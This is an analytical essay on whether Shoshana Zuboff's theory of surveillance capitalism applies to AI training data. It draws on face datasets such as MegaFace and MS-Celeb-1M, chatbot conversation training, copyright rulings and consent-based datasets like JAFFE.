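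Kapczynski also criticises Zuboff for hardly discussing monopoly. Google handled 89 per cent of American internet searches at the time, and Google and Facebook together took 63 per cent of online ad spending in 2017. Zuboff calls Amazon's anticompetitive practices a "vital" issue but treats them as a separate one. In her theory, a dominant company matters mainly because it has cornered the supply of data. Others, including the writer Cory Doctorow, think that monopoly is the main problem and that breaking up the companies should come first.

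Zuboff has an answer to critics who blame monopoly. She thinks companies collect so much data because they compete to offer advertisers the best predictions, so splitting Google into three might produce three companies with the same reason to collect it. I don't find this decisive, since Google and Facebook compete hard for advertisers but not very hard for users.

A rival that had to win users could promise to record less about them. More competition for users might therefore protect them, while more competition for advertisers might harm them.

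### Is personal data sold at all?

Monthly Review's editors say companies sell people's information to the highest bidder, while Zuboff says they keep it and sell predictions. In *Data as asset?* (2021), Birch, Cochrane and Ward looked for the data in the companies' financial accounts.

*What Kind of Asset is Our Digital Personal Data?* (2021), on a Duke University website, summarises research into whether personal data is the main asset of large technology companies. If it were, it ought to appear among their intangible assets, valuable things without physical form such as patents and brands. Among the 200 largest American corporations, intangibles rose from under 1 per cent of total assets to more than 30 per cent by 2016, but they made up less than 10 per cent at Amazon and Google, and 15 per cent at Facebook. The researchers then went through about ten years of earnings calls, in which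 executives present results and financial analysts question them. Hardly anybody mentioned personal data, and the analysts asked about users and how the company would make money from them.

Birch and colleagues conclude that the companies treat users, and the time and clicks users give them, as the asset. A company first defines and counts its users, then ties them into a set of connected products and uses its terms of service and technical barriers to keep control of the records they generate. Investors then value the company on the income they expect from those users. Birch and colleagues also point out that people sign away the rights of friends and relatives when they let an app see their contacts.

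The balance sheets are weak evidence because accounting rules mostly exclude intangibles that a company hasn't bought, so data that Google collected itself would be missing however valuable it was. The calls are better evidence. Executives may have had reasons to avoid the words "personal data", but analysts, who are paid to ask about whatever drives profits, hardly used them either.

This finding makes Birch and colleagues' account somewhat different from Zuboff's. They hold that a company can profit from user numbers even if its predictions never change anyone's behavior. Relying on user numbers also makes the business fragile, because bots and click farms can fake users and clicks.

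In *When data is capital* (2019), Jathan Sadowski compares data to capital as Marx described it. For Marx, money becomes capital when its owner uses it to buy goods, sells them for more money and starts again, with no natural stopping point. Sadowski thinks companies now treat data in a similar way, using it to build products that bring in more data. He quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said that large companies sometimes launch products "not for the revenue, but for the data" and make money from the data through a different product. This explains why companies store records for which they have no buyer or particular use in mind, a practice that is awkward to explain with Zuboff's model.

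These descriptions lead to different complaints and remedies. The table adds rent, the income from controlling access to something others need.

| What data is | How the holder profits | Who has a complaint | Remedy that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity | Sells it | People whose data others sell without asking or paying them | A share of the price, or a ban on the sale |
| Asset | Keeps control of it for the income it will bring | Users who cannot see their records or take them elsewhere | Limits on terms of service, and a right to move data |
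| Capital | Uses it to build products that gather more | Everybody within reach of the collection | Caps on what companies may collect and hold, or public ownership |
| Source of rent | Charges others for access | Those who pay too much or cannot get in | Breaking up the holder, or access at a regulated price |

Sadowski himself proposes the caps, and compares them to the controls some governments place on moving money across borders. He also mentions running parts of the data economy as public infrastructure. Morozov wants collective forms of data ownership, and thinks Zuboff's wording rules them out. She calls human experience the fictitious commodity, and nobody proposes public ownership of experience, whereas people could own data together. Zuboff regards talk of owning data as a way of accepting the system, and thinks better terms would not make it right, just as they would not make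 child labour right.

The critics also disagree about whether anybody has taken anything. Lucas, like Morozov, thinks theft is the wrong word, because a copy leaves the original where it was. He says that if someone spies on him and writes down what he does, his behaviour is "still no less mine". Sadowski answers that taking something without consent is theft, even if the thing is immaterial. Lucas is right that the person has lost no property, but people can be wronged without losing property. If someone photographs a woman through her bedroom window, the wrong is in the watching and in what the watcher does with the picture. This is close to Zuboff's idea of decision rights.

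It is easier to argue that users are exploited if they resemble workers. *Surveillance Capitalism: a Marx-inspired account* compares the two closely and applies Marx's ideas of alienation and exploitation to users. Lucas thinks it is a muddle to call posting on Facebook productive labour, and he treats the demand for "Wages for Facebook" as half a joke. Sadowski avoids the question of labour by comparing what people got for their data with what the company made. Flickr users at least got a place to keep photographs, but the other people in the pictures, who were most of the people in MegaFace, got nothing.

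The second half of his test is harder to apply, because the value of data grows faster than its quantity. One of MegaFace's 3.3 million photographs was worth almost nothing alone, and a face recognition company would not have noticed its absence. Savona (2020) would give people authorship rights and make platforms pay them, but any such scheme has to decide how to divide value that exists only in the whole collection.

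### A secret training set and a licensed one

When Meta trains a model on Facebook posts, it does not have to sell them, so a law against selling personal data would not apply. The posts are an asset while Meta holds them. They become capital in Sadowski's sense if the model attracts people whose conversations then help to train the next model.

People can do less about the use of their data when the dataset is secret. Hill and Krolik could trace the Papas through the account numbers in MegaFace, but a company that trains on its own servers need not give anyone such a list. Kapczynski's argument suggests why this may be hard to change, since a company could call the contents of its training set a trade secret and treat an order to publish them as a seizure of property. Zuboff's idea of epistemic inequality fits this case well, even if nobody sells a prediction, because only the company can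 read the collection.

Google and OpenAI pay Reddit a kind of rent, though their agreements look more like the sale of a commodity. Reddit keeps the posts it supplies and can charge several companies for the same ones. It can collect this rent only if outsiders can't take the posts without paying, which gives it a strong reason to sue scrapers. Winning would protect Reddit's fees but would not give the people who wrote the posts a say in who trains on them.

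*Data value and data governance* (2026), a working paper, describes the problem as partly one of accumulation, in which some firms and regions of the world gather most of the value that data produces. Paying Reddit's users a share of the fee would partly address this, but it wouldn't help the sister whose illness one of them had described, because she wrote no post and has no account to pay. A rule about what companies may use, such as Sadowski's limits or Zuboff's ban, would serve her better.

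## The case that AI training extracts personal data in the same way

Zuboff thinks her theory already covers AI. In December 2025 the Spanish newspaper El País quoted her as saying that AI is surveillance capitalism "continuing to evolve and expand". She has announced a book on AI, but it has not appeared. Profile Books lists an untitled book by Zuboff for 18 March 2027, but its description is about democracy and does not mention AI. A book of hers published in Russian in 2025 is also about democracy, judging by Pobedonostsev's review, *The Anti-Democratic Counterrevolution of Surveillance Capitalism*.

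For now, the case for extending Zuboff's theory to training has to come from her earlier work and from other writers. It is strongest at the first step, taking people's experience without asking, which is what she objects to. Someone who accepts that objection to Google's use of search logs has little reason to drop it when a company uses similar records to train a chatbot. It is harder to say whether training also counts as "surveillance capitalism", because her definition requires somebody to make money from predicting behaviour.

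### Four stages and three kinds of data

Zuboff describes a process in which companies claim people's experience, record and process it, and sell the result. The three main kinds of personal training data fit these stages differently.

| Stage | Scraped photographs | Posts on a platform | Conversations with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming | Researchers treat any face they can find online as available | The platform's terms let it reuse what people post | The company's terms let it train on chats unless the user refuses |
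| Recording | A program downloads pictures and crops out the faces | The platform has stored the posts for years | The company keeps the chats, in Anthropic's case for up to five years |
| Processing | Training produces a model that can compare any two faces | Training makes the wording of the posts more probable | Training on the chats shapes the next version of the chatbot |
| Selling | Companies charge for matching faces | The platform sells AI products of its own, or licenses the posts to other developers | The company charges for using the chatbot |

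Face recognition researchers describe pictures of people who were not posing for them as "in the wild". *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"* (Harvey, 2021) traces the phrase's popularity to a 2007 collection of 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, taken from Yahoo's news pages. The phrase suggests that anyone may photograph people as they would wildlife. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, researchers pointed a camera with an 800-millimetre lens out of an office window and programmed it to take pictures between classes. They photographed more than 1,700 students and staff, who had no way of knowing. American defence and intelligence agencies helped pay for the work.

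Chatbot companies claim personal data more openly. A user who read Anthropic's 2025 terms and did not opt out has arguably agreed to them, whereas nobody crossing the lawn in Colorado had agreed to anything. But a man who asks a chatbot how to help his sister through an illness shares her information under those terms as well as his own, and she may never find out.

Platforms stored the pictures and comments people posted for their friends so that they could display them, and years later claimed them for AI training. This closely resembles Zuboff's behavioural surplus, since a platform can show a post to somebody's friends without training a model on it. Her early examples were traces people left without meaning to, such as clicks, whereas people write posts on purpose. But they wrote those posts for particular readers, and Zuboff also counts the unintended signals in deliberate posts as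 surplus.

The parallel is closest in how the data is processed, since the same kind of training sets the weights of a model that predicts clicks and of a language model. The Intercept quotes Zuboff as writing that surveillance capitalism "feeds on every aspect of every human's experience". That exaggerates what advertising companies do, since they mostly want to know what people might buy. It is closer to the truth for language model developers, who can train on a recipe, a family quarrel or a prayer.

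At the selling stage, photographs fit Zuboff's theory better than text does. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) lists Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Megvii and Kairos among the companies that offered face recognition to other firms as an online service. The customer gets an estimate of whether two photographs show the same person. The estimate is about who somebody is, whereas Zuboff's prediction products are about what somebody will do. Still, the buyers often want to find or stop the person in the picture, who has no part in the deal. According to Harvey, a public records request by The New York Times showed that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and police in Turkey and Denmark had used MegaFace.

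Text is a harder case because the buyer and the source of the data can be the same person. Somebody who pays for a chatbot gets a better one if the company trains on everybody's chats, which resembles the reinvestment cycle, the early Google practice to which Zuboff has no objection. The sister's case is a better reason to extend Zuboff's criticism to chatbots, because she supplied the most sensitive part of the conversation and the company trained on it without asking her. A weaker reason is that the improved chatbot also goes to strangers and employers who contributed nothing, since Google's spelling corrections helped strangers too.

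### Microsoft's list of a million names

Microsoft's face dataset MS-Celeb-1M, published in 2016, went through all four stages. In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016), all at Microsoft Research, challenged other researchers to write software that could recognise one million celebrities, which they thought might help with captioning pictures and analysing news video. Because celebrities often share names with other people, the team linked each face to an entry in a knowledge base, a database that gives every person a separate identifier. This made the pictures more revealing than MegaFace's, which had no names attached.

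Microsoft released a list of one million people's names, along with about 10 million pictures, copied from the web, of nearly 100,000 of them. Researchers could use the list to search for pictures of the other 900,000 or so. *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) reports that researchers at a laboratory SenseTime runs with the Chinese University of Hong Kong used the names as search terms and collected about 7 million pictures of another 285,000 people.

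Most of the people in Microsoft's pictures were American and British actors, who may expect strangers to collect photographs of them. Many others had needed to be visible online for their work. Harvey found 69,219 pictures of 798 journalists. The collection includes 108 pictures of Morozov, who reviewed Zuboff's book critically, and 104 of Doctorow, who blames monopoly.

Zuboff is on the list too, but Microsoft released no pictures of her. Harvey thinks it more likely than not that some participant has since collected her face, though he can't show that anyone did. Her case shows the claiming stage separately from the rest, because Microsoft had listed her among the people whose faces researchers should gather before anyone had copied a photograph of her.

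Microsoft's terms allowed only non-commercial research. To find out who used the dataset, Harvey read the research papers that cited it and confirmed more than 100 whose work would have required downloading the pictures. Some were by staff of Canon, Hitachi, IBM, Huawei, Megvii and SenseTime, and of China's National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military controls. Researchers at the military university, working with others affiliated with Microsoft's Asian laboratory, used the faces to work out how light had fallen on them, which could help with three-dimensional face recognition. SenseTime used the dataset to develop software that inferred a person's race and the size of their eyes, nose and chin. Microsoft also held a contest with the dataset in 2017, and the winner, a Beijing company called OrionStar, announced its score in a press release.

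These papers show that the companies had the pictures, but not that any company trained a product on them. Harvey argues plausibly that research and products are hard to keep apart, but that isn't evidence about a particular product. His most alarming example lacks such evidence too. In 2021 the research firm IPVM found documents describing a system that Huawei and Neusoft were building so that Chinese authorities could track foreign journalists. Huawei's researchers had trained on MS-Celeb-1M for a 2018 paper, but nobody has shown that this work contributed to the tracking system.

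### Why withdrawing the dataset did not end its use

Microsoft took down the dataset's website in 2019, after Harvey's research and an investigation by the Financial Times. It told the newspaper that "the research challenge is over". *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, gives a different reason, that the collection included people who merely had to maintain an online presence. Microsoft did not give the newspaper that reason, and the explanation it did give did not commit it to doing anything about copies other people already had.

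After the website came down, the dataset soon reappeared on Academic Torrents, where users share files directly with one another. By 10 June 2019, people in at least nine countries were sharing it, and others had downloaded it 44 times.

Other researchers had also made new datasets from it, and these stayed in use. That October, a group at Imperial College London helped run a face recognition contest with prize money from Huawei, and offered entrants a cleaned version of 5,179,510 pictures of 93,431 people. Another set of researchers built Racial Faces in the Wild to measure whether face recognition works worse for some races than others. They sorted Microsoft's pictures into four racial groups by uploading them to software owned by Megvii, which sent the same people's faces to one more surveillance company. Microsoft's own researchers were still using the original in November 2019 for software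 that reads facial movements, and they published a smaller version of it.

Counts of the later use are rough. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites research by Peng and colleagues on MS-Celeb-1M and two other withdrawn image collections, which researchers were still using hundreds of times in published papers months after the withdrawals. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. Use may well have fallen, but the search could easily have missed some projects, because all four came from a Google search and searching GitHub directly found none.

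*Multimodal datasets* concludes that retraction is the wrong remedy for a troubling dataset and recommends a stricter licence to keep such data inside research. MS-Celeb-1M gives reason to doubt that a licence would work either, since it had a research-only licence from the start.

Withdrawing a dataset also doesn't recall the models trained on it. Dulhanty and Wong tested a model that the Imperial group had trained on its cleaned copy. They chose 1,000 people who were in the training data and 1,000 who were not, and used 50 photographs of each. For every photograph, the model had to find the same person among more than a million MegaFace pictures of strangers. It ranked the right person first 79.71 per cent of the time for people in the training data and 75.73 per cent of the time for the others.

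The four-point difference suggests that being in the training data makes a person somewhat easier to find, although the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as fame. Nearly all of the difference came from women, for whom the gap was almost seven points, compared with about one for men. The result for people outside the training data matters more for the comparison with Zuboff. The Imperial group used pictures of about 93,000 people to make a tool that could usually pick out people who were not among them. This goes further than Google's click predictions because the tool works on people who have never used the company's services.

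### From research papers to patents

MS-Celeb-1M could be an unusually bad case. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) studied the whole field of computer vision, which deals with images and video. They gathered more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Patents must describe what an invention does, and their citations link it to the research it draws on. When the team checked these links by hand, more than 99 per cent were right, though the data missed about a fifth of the links that existed.

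Six researchers then read 100 papers and 100 patents citing them, chosen at random from the later years, and recorded what kind of data each technology was meant to extract.

| What the technology extracts data about | Example | Documents out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | People walking, shopping or attending an event | 74 |
| Parts of the body | Faces, eye movements, "suspicious" expressions | 62 |
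| Human spaces | Homes, offices, roads, borders | 34 |
| Other traces of people | A sketch of an item of clothing, used to search for it | 6 |
| Unspecified | "Images" or "objects" | 22 |
| Only non-human things | | 2 |

The 2023 paper reports that 90 per cent of the documents extracted data about people, but its own counts add up to 176 out of 200, or 88 per cent. Nature published a journal version in 2025, and Nature Asia's press release (2025) gives separate figures of 90 per cent for papers and 86 per cent for patents, which match the counts. Some documents in the "unspecified" group probably extracted data about people too. One paper about classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but the objects in its first figure include, in tiny type, "person" and "person sitting".

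Kalluri and colleagues also searched all the patents by computer for words that indicate surveillance. Of the 1990s papers that patents cited, half were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For papers from the 2010s, the share was 79 per cent, and the number of such papers had risen from about 330 to about 1,840. The pattern held for most universities, companies and countries in the study. Trinity College Dublin, where Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers, works, lists Microsoft first among the institutions producing such papers. Sadowski, commenting in Nature, saw in the results "an intimate relationship between academic research and surveillance applications".

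A single indicator word was enough to make a patent count as surveillance. Patent lawyers often list every use they can think of, so a patent for a sharper camera may mention security once and never lead to a security product. The hand count is also broad, since a car that detects a pedestrian in order to brake extracts data about her, as does a camera that follows her round a shop. Kalluri and colleagues think their figures are, if anything, too low, because vague words such as "objects" conceal so much. Overcounting and undercounting are both likely, and the study doesn't establish which is larger.

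The study also measures what the finished technology does, and it provides little evidence about where the training pictures came from. It still supports extending the idea of surveillance capitalism to AI training, because if most vision research is about observing people, a company that takes faces to train a vision model will usually be building something to record more faces. Zuboff described the same loop at Google, where profits from people's records paid for collecting more of them.

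### Competition for cheap data

Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025), in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, apply Zuboff's argument about competition to companies that make chatbots and image generators. They argue that larger models perform better but need more training data, so a shortage of data is the main limit on a company's progress. A company with a weaker model loses users to its rivals, so each company wants as much data as it can get at the lowest cost. The easiest cost to cut is payment to the people who wrote the material or appear in it.

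Suppose a company wants ten million photographs, as many as MS-Celeb-1M held, and asking permission and paying would cost a dollar per photograph. It would spend $10 million, while a rival that scraped the web would spend little beyond storage and engineers' time. The rival could spend the difference on computers and probably release the better model. A scrupulous manager might pay once but would find it hard to keep paying. A law that made both companies pay would remove the scrupulous one's disadvantage, which is a reason to regulate that doesn't depend on thinking badly of anyone who works there.

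Feldman and colleagues expect users to come under pressure next. They predict that people who need a chatbot to keep up at work won't easily be able to refuse its terms, and will have to hand over personal data to use it. They also expect companies to nudge users to share more. So far the forecast is only partly right, since Anthropic's users can still opt out.

The evidence that profit is the cause is less convincing. Feldman and colleagues describe how OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and then lost many of the people who had cared most about its original aims. Money changed the organisation but did not start the scraping. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from about eight million web pages, a month before it set up the for-profit arm. University researchers scraped faces because they wanted to compete with companies that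 kept their pictures private. Google reportedly had 200 million pictures of 8 million people and Facebook 500 million pictures of 10 million. Competition for scientific results seems to encourage the use of free data about as strongly as competition for customers does. Anyone who blames capitalism for the practice has to explain why non-profits and universities did the same, although they were partly trying to catch up with companies.

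Companies also now pay for some of their data. Besides the Reddit deals, Microsoft bought access in 2024 to the catalogue of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis. Feldman and colleagues could reply that most of the publisher's authors receive none of the money. Companies can also train on text that other models have written, or on exercises that a program marks, and neither requires new personal data. If these methods keep improving, companies may feel less pressure to take people's words, although Anthropic's turn to consumer chats suggests that they still value data from real people.

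People are in a weaker position with AI training than with advertising. To sell an advertisement for running shoes, Google has to know something about the person who will see it, and it would lose money if all runners hid their searches. A company training a model can replace one person's photographs or posts with almost anybody else's, so it has no reason to follow any individual, but also no reason to bargain with one. Zuboff's description of people as raw material fits training better than advertising.

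Feldman and colleagues propose training AI on material that volunteers contribute, as they do to Wikipedia. They accept that such a project might struggle to grow large enough, control quality and avoid its volunteers' biases. Their own argument about competition suggests that it would also struggle to keep its users unless commercial companies had to pay for their data.

### Crawford's wider idea of extraction

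Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, treats the whole industry as extractive in her 2021 book Atlas of AI. Her account doesn't depend on anyone selling predictions. She starts at a lithium mine in Silver Peak, Nevada, because the batteries in electronic devices need lithium, then turns to workers in Amazon's warehouses and people who label training data for very little pay. She then describes data as one more thing the industry takes cheaply from people and places with little power to refuse.

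Crawford's main example is a set of police photographs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, shares arrest pictures of people who have since died so that researchers can test face recognition on them. Many of those people look distressed, and some have visible injuries. They had no choice about being photographed, and nobody asked them or their families about this use. She argues that once such a picture joins a dataset, the people using it treat it as equipment rather than as a picture of someone, and the story behind it no longer matters to them. For this reason she distrusts the slogan that data is the new oil, which makes records of people's lives sound like a raw material found in the ground.

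Crawford's account fits MS-Celeb-1M better than Zuboff's theory does. Microsoft gave the dataset away, and it contained no predictions of anyone's behavior. For Crawford, the extraction was complete when researchers began treating a journalist's face as test material, whether or not anyone ever sold a product. Her account can also explain why universities and governments extract data as companies do, which competition for profit cannot explain.

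The drawback of her idea is its breadth. A mine, a warehouse and a dataset have different victims and would need different laws. Zuboff's narrower account lets us ask which records a particular company took, what it made from them and who paid. For the police photographs, those questions would miss most of what is wrong. The agency sells no predictions, and people who have died can't be steered towards buying anything, but the agency is still using pictures of people on some of the worst days of their lives without anyone's permission.

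## The case that training a model is a different activity

Crawford's idea of extraction covers almost any collection of data about people. Zuboff's theory is narrower, and much AI training fits it poorly. A chatbot company can use its customers' conversations to improve the service they pay for. A published book is not an accidental trace of someone's behavior, and a general-purpose model does not predict what any particular person will do. These differences matter a lot when the data is text that its author chose to publish, but much less when it is a photograph of someone who has never heard of the dataset.

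### Conversations and the reinvestment cycle

Training a chatbot on its users' conversations looks like the reinvestment cycle. Zuboff's wording supports this, because she counts as surplus only data that is "more than what is required for product and service improvements". Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to explain a tax form, gets a muddled answer and rewords her question. If the company trains its next model on that exchange, and that model explains the form properly, the exchange has been used to improve the product and is not surplus.

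Those who want to extend the theory can reply that the improved model also goes to people whose conversations didn't improve it. Feldman and colleagues describe how developers sell companies and individuals metered access to their models, usually charging by the token (a word or piece of a word). A bank that buys access for its call centre benefits from the tax question without having contributed anything.

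This reply would also apply to Google in the years when Zuboff has no complaint about it. Its main business then was licensing its search engine to other websites, so it was already selling outsiders a product that its users' searches had improved. If selling the improved product to third parties is enough to make surplus, Google never had a reinvestment cycle. Zuboff does write that in this period "all the value that users created" went back to them, and that Google "wasn't yet capitalism". But applying that standard strictly would mean condemning any business that learns from its customers and makes a profit, such as a bakery that notices which loaves sell out.

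Zuboff has a better answer in her remarks on things people buy. She counts a smart thermostat as surveillance capitalism even though its owner has paid for it, because she thinks the device is mainly there to collect data. A diagram in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, reproduced in *Foundations for a Lens of Quantum Governance* (2026), shows the reinvestment cycle continuing after the discovery of surplus, but "subordinated" to the new business. So a company can't refute the charge just by pointing out that its service keeps getting better. But a critic would still have to show that a chatbot company values the conversations more than the subscriptions. That is hard to believe of the paid version and easier to believe of the free one, where the conversations may be most of what the company gets.

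The test is also harder to apply to chatbots than to search, because there is no separate spelling model and click model to compare. A chatbot company typically trains one set of weights on everything and uses it to answer both the woman with the tax form and the bank's customers. Nobody can divide her conversation into a part that served her and a part left over. The finished model's uses can still be separated, so the classification has to wait until the company decides what to do with it.

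For people who were not using the service, the test breaks down in a different way.

| Data | Service the person was using | Does training improve that service for them? |
|---|---|---|
| A subscriber's conversations | The chatbot | Yes, if they go on using it |
| What those conversations reveal about the subscriber's sister | None | No |
| A Facebook user's public posts | Facebook | Only if Meta puts its AI models into Facebook and the user wants them there |
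| A stranger's face in MegaFace | None | No |

Where there is no service, one can say either that all the data is surplus or that the word doesn't apply. Opponents of extending the theory will prefer the second reading. They can argue that Zuboff designed the concept for companies that watch their own users, and that researchers who copy strangers' photographs are doing something else, which may be just as bad but can already be described in plain words.

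The first reading is closer to how Zuboff writes. She complains about Amazon's agreement to put Echo speakers in the nearly 5,000 rooms of a Las Vegas resort, whose guests had not bought them, and about data collection on roads and throughout cities, where most people are passing by. But the companies she has in mind want to predict what passers-by will do, while the makers of MegaFace were not trying to predict the behavior of the people in their dataset.

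### Expression and trace

In *You Are the Object of Facebook's Secret Extraction* (2021), an essay for The New York Times, Zuboff writes that Google first based its predictions on trails that users had "unknowingly left behind". A novelist who publishes a chapter does so knowingly. She chose the words, wanted strangers to read them, and must have expected some readers to learn from them. Someone who posts a long answer about how to repair a boiler is in much the same position. If surveillance is wrong because the people being watched don't know they are making a record, that objection doesn't apply to training on published writing.

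Zuboff's account covers more than accidental traces. The Intercept quotes a passage from her book that lists political debate on Facebook alongside a search for health information, as if there were no important difference between them. She counts even the exclamation marks in a post as surplus.

Advertisers and AI developers use writing differently, which partly weakens the case for extending Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism to language models. An advertising company that counts exclamation marks wants to infer what sort of person the writer is, and it doesn't care what she was arguing. Training a language model is nearly the opposite, because it uses the writer's own words and doesn't require learning anything about her. She may resent this more than the advertising, because the company wants her work rather than information about her shopping. But her complaint is more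 about copying than surveillance.

This defence only covers the author. The sister in a post about her illness expressed nothing, and neither did the boy in Las Vegas whose uncle photographed a family reunion. The photograph was the uncle's expression, since he picked the moment and decided what to include. But a program that trains a face recognition model crops away nearly everything he chose and keeps the boy's face, a trace that the boy did not compose for anybody.

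Conversations with a chatbot fall between the two. People choose their words to get an answer, and they haven't published anything. The argument that authors should expect readers doesn't apply, so a company that trains on conversations needs a different defence, either that training improves the service or that the user agreed.

### What a general model predicts

An estimate of how likely a runner is to click on a shoe ad is a prediction product in Zuboff's sense. A language model doesn't fit the term very well, even though engineers say it predicts the next word. The high probability it gives to "sugar" after "a cup of" reflects how English is written, and a grocer couldn't use it to work out which customers are about to run out of sugar.

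Because writing is something people do, a critic could call the model a forecast of what people in general would write. The objection has some merit. A company could ask a model how pensioners would react to a rise in bus fares and sell the answer to a bus operator, and that answer would be a prediction about a group in Zuboff's sense. But the company would create the prediction product by asking the question and selling the answer. The same model could also be used for other tasks, such as correcting someone's French.

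The buyers are different too. A person who pays for a chatbot to tidy up a job application isn't trying to predict what other people will do. Zuboff thinks people lost their power over companies when they stopped being the customers. Subscribers regain some of that power because they can cancel.

How much influence people regain as paying customers depends on what they object to. A novelist who subscribes to a chatbot pays for its answers, so if she cancels, the company loses her monthly fee but keeps whatever her writing contributed to the model. The people in a face dataset have even less influence, because the customers for face recognition are companies and police forces. If a chatbot company also sells advertising, the buyer and the user are again different parties, and Zuboff's theory applies directly to that part of the business.

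### Lawful reuse

People learn from published work without asking the author, and AI companies argue that training is similar. In June 2025 two federal judges in California largely ruled for the companies on copyright. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on authors' books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it lacked good evidence of harm to the market for their books, and he warned that such copying will often be illegal. The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) that Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

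The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite conclusion on 29 September 2026. It held that ROSS Intelligence's use of case summaries from Westlaw, a competing database, to train a legal search tool was not fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use is still an open question.

All three rulings concern copyright, not privacy. A court deciding whether a use is fair weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. These factors do not include whether the people described in the work consented. Copyright also does not protect facts, which are what privacy complaints are usually about. If someone writes a post about her sister's illness, copyright may protect the wording but not the fact that her sister is ill. A ruling against authors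 would therefore not change the sister's position.

The comparison with a human reader is limited, partly because of how much of the text a model keeps. Even if the comparison were perfect, it would excuse only the learning, not any later disclosure. A reader who learned of the illness from a post and told the sister's employer could not defend himself by saying that he had read the post lawfully.

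Michael Lyons, a professor of image arts and science at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, makes the same distinction between copyright and consent for photographs in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020). The paper is about Crawford and another of the AI industry's best-known critics.

### A dataset with consent

In 1996 Lyons and two psychologists at Kyushu University, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, made a set of photographs that they called JAFFE, for Japanese Female Facial Expression. Lyons (2021) describes the procedure in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*. Kamachi recruited ten female volunteers. Each sat facing a camera behind a sheet of clear, slightly reflective plastic and took the pictures herself with a remote shutter while watching her reflection. The researchers gave her words for happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust and fear, and she posed three or four versions of each, along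 with an expressionless face. The public version contains 213 pictures. Sixty other women then rated the pictures on a five-point scale for each of the six words.

The team wanted to test a mathematical model based on cells in the brain's visual cortex. If the model was any good, pairs of faces that it measured as similar would also look similar to people. The team used no machine learning. The volunteers had agreed to let their pictures be used in non-commercial scientific research, and the team later shared the set with other scientists on those terms.

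Lyons contrasts constructed datasets, such as JAFFE, with scraped ones. He points out that one can find out exactly who owns the copyright in a constructed dataset and what the people in it agreed to, whereas for a scraped one this is uncertain or unknown. He thinks the phrase "training set" hides this difference by covering both kinds.

JAFFE did become a training set. In 1997 a computer vision researcher, Zhengyou Zhang, suggested training a neural network to sort the expressions, and he and Lyons worked on it together. Many other researchers then used the pictures to compare their own programs. This surprised Lyons, who by 2007 was publicly questioning the value of such work. He says most of these studies are academic exercises that nobody could put to practical use.

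Opponents of extending Zuboff's theory to model training have a very strong example in a dataset of identifiable women's faces that researchers used to train models. The women had agreed to scientific use of their pictures, and the terms ruled out commercial use. Calling this surveillance capitalism would be absurd. MegaFace was used for much the same kind of training, so whatever is wrong with it must lie in how its makers got the faces or in what others did with them.

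Consent given for a constructed dataset has its own weaknesses. The women had agreed to scientific research in general, in connection with a study of perception, and probably weren't thinking of neural networks. For more than twenty years the team also let people download the pictures after reading the conditions, so the women's protection depended on strangers following those conditions.

A dataset can also respect the people in it and still help surveil others. FERET, another constructed set that Lyons cites for its consent procedures, was made to advance face recognition. According to a caption in AnOther Magazine's *Training Humans at Fondazione Prada*, a US military counterdrug programme paid for it. Its subjects agreed to be photographed, but their consent does not cover the people whom such systems later identify. Lyons managed a team in the FERET competition of 1995, was uncomfortable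 working on surveillance and soon left the field.

Lyons had a similar experience with software that reads emotions. At a workshop in 2000, he asked the other speakers whether they worried that their research might be used for surveillance. Three of the four organisers later founded Affectiva and Emotient, companies that sold emotion recognition. Lyons notes Zuboff's view that Affectiva had good intentions at first but was drawn into surveillance capitalism anyway.

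### The exhibition in Milan

In September 2019 Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen opened "Training Humans", an exhibition of photograph collections that researchers had used to train computer vision systems, at the Prada Foundation's gallery in Milan. Paglen writes on his studio's page about the exhibition that he and Crawford wanted to "open up the black boxes" and show how such systems work.

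Crawford and Paglen's essay *Excavating AI* concentrates on ImageNet, a scraped dataset of more than 14 million labelled images. Paid workers sorted the images at an average of 50 a minute. ImageNet had 2,833 categories for people, many of them insulting. A pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labelled a "snob", and a child in sunglasses a "failure". Crawford and Paglen objected to the labels and to the collection of people's selfies and holiday pictures without their knowledge.

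Crawford and Paglen also trained their own model on ImageNet's categories of people. ImageNet Roulette let anyone upload a picture and see how the model labeled it. It was an effective demonstration, and it didn't keep the uploaded pictures. But the people in ImageNet had no more say over this model than over anyone else's model, so Crawford and Paglen must have thought that training on scraped faces without permission is sometimes justified.

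Soon afterwards, ImageNet's managers said they had identified 438 "unsafe" categories and another 1,155 that could offend in some contexts, and were removing the images, about 600,000 in total. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that they had been working on the problem for a year. Crawford and Paglen said that ImageNet Roulette had "achieved its aims".

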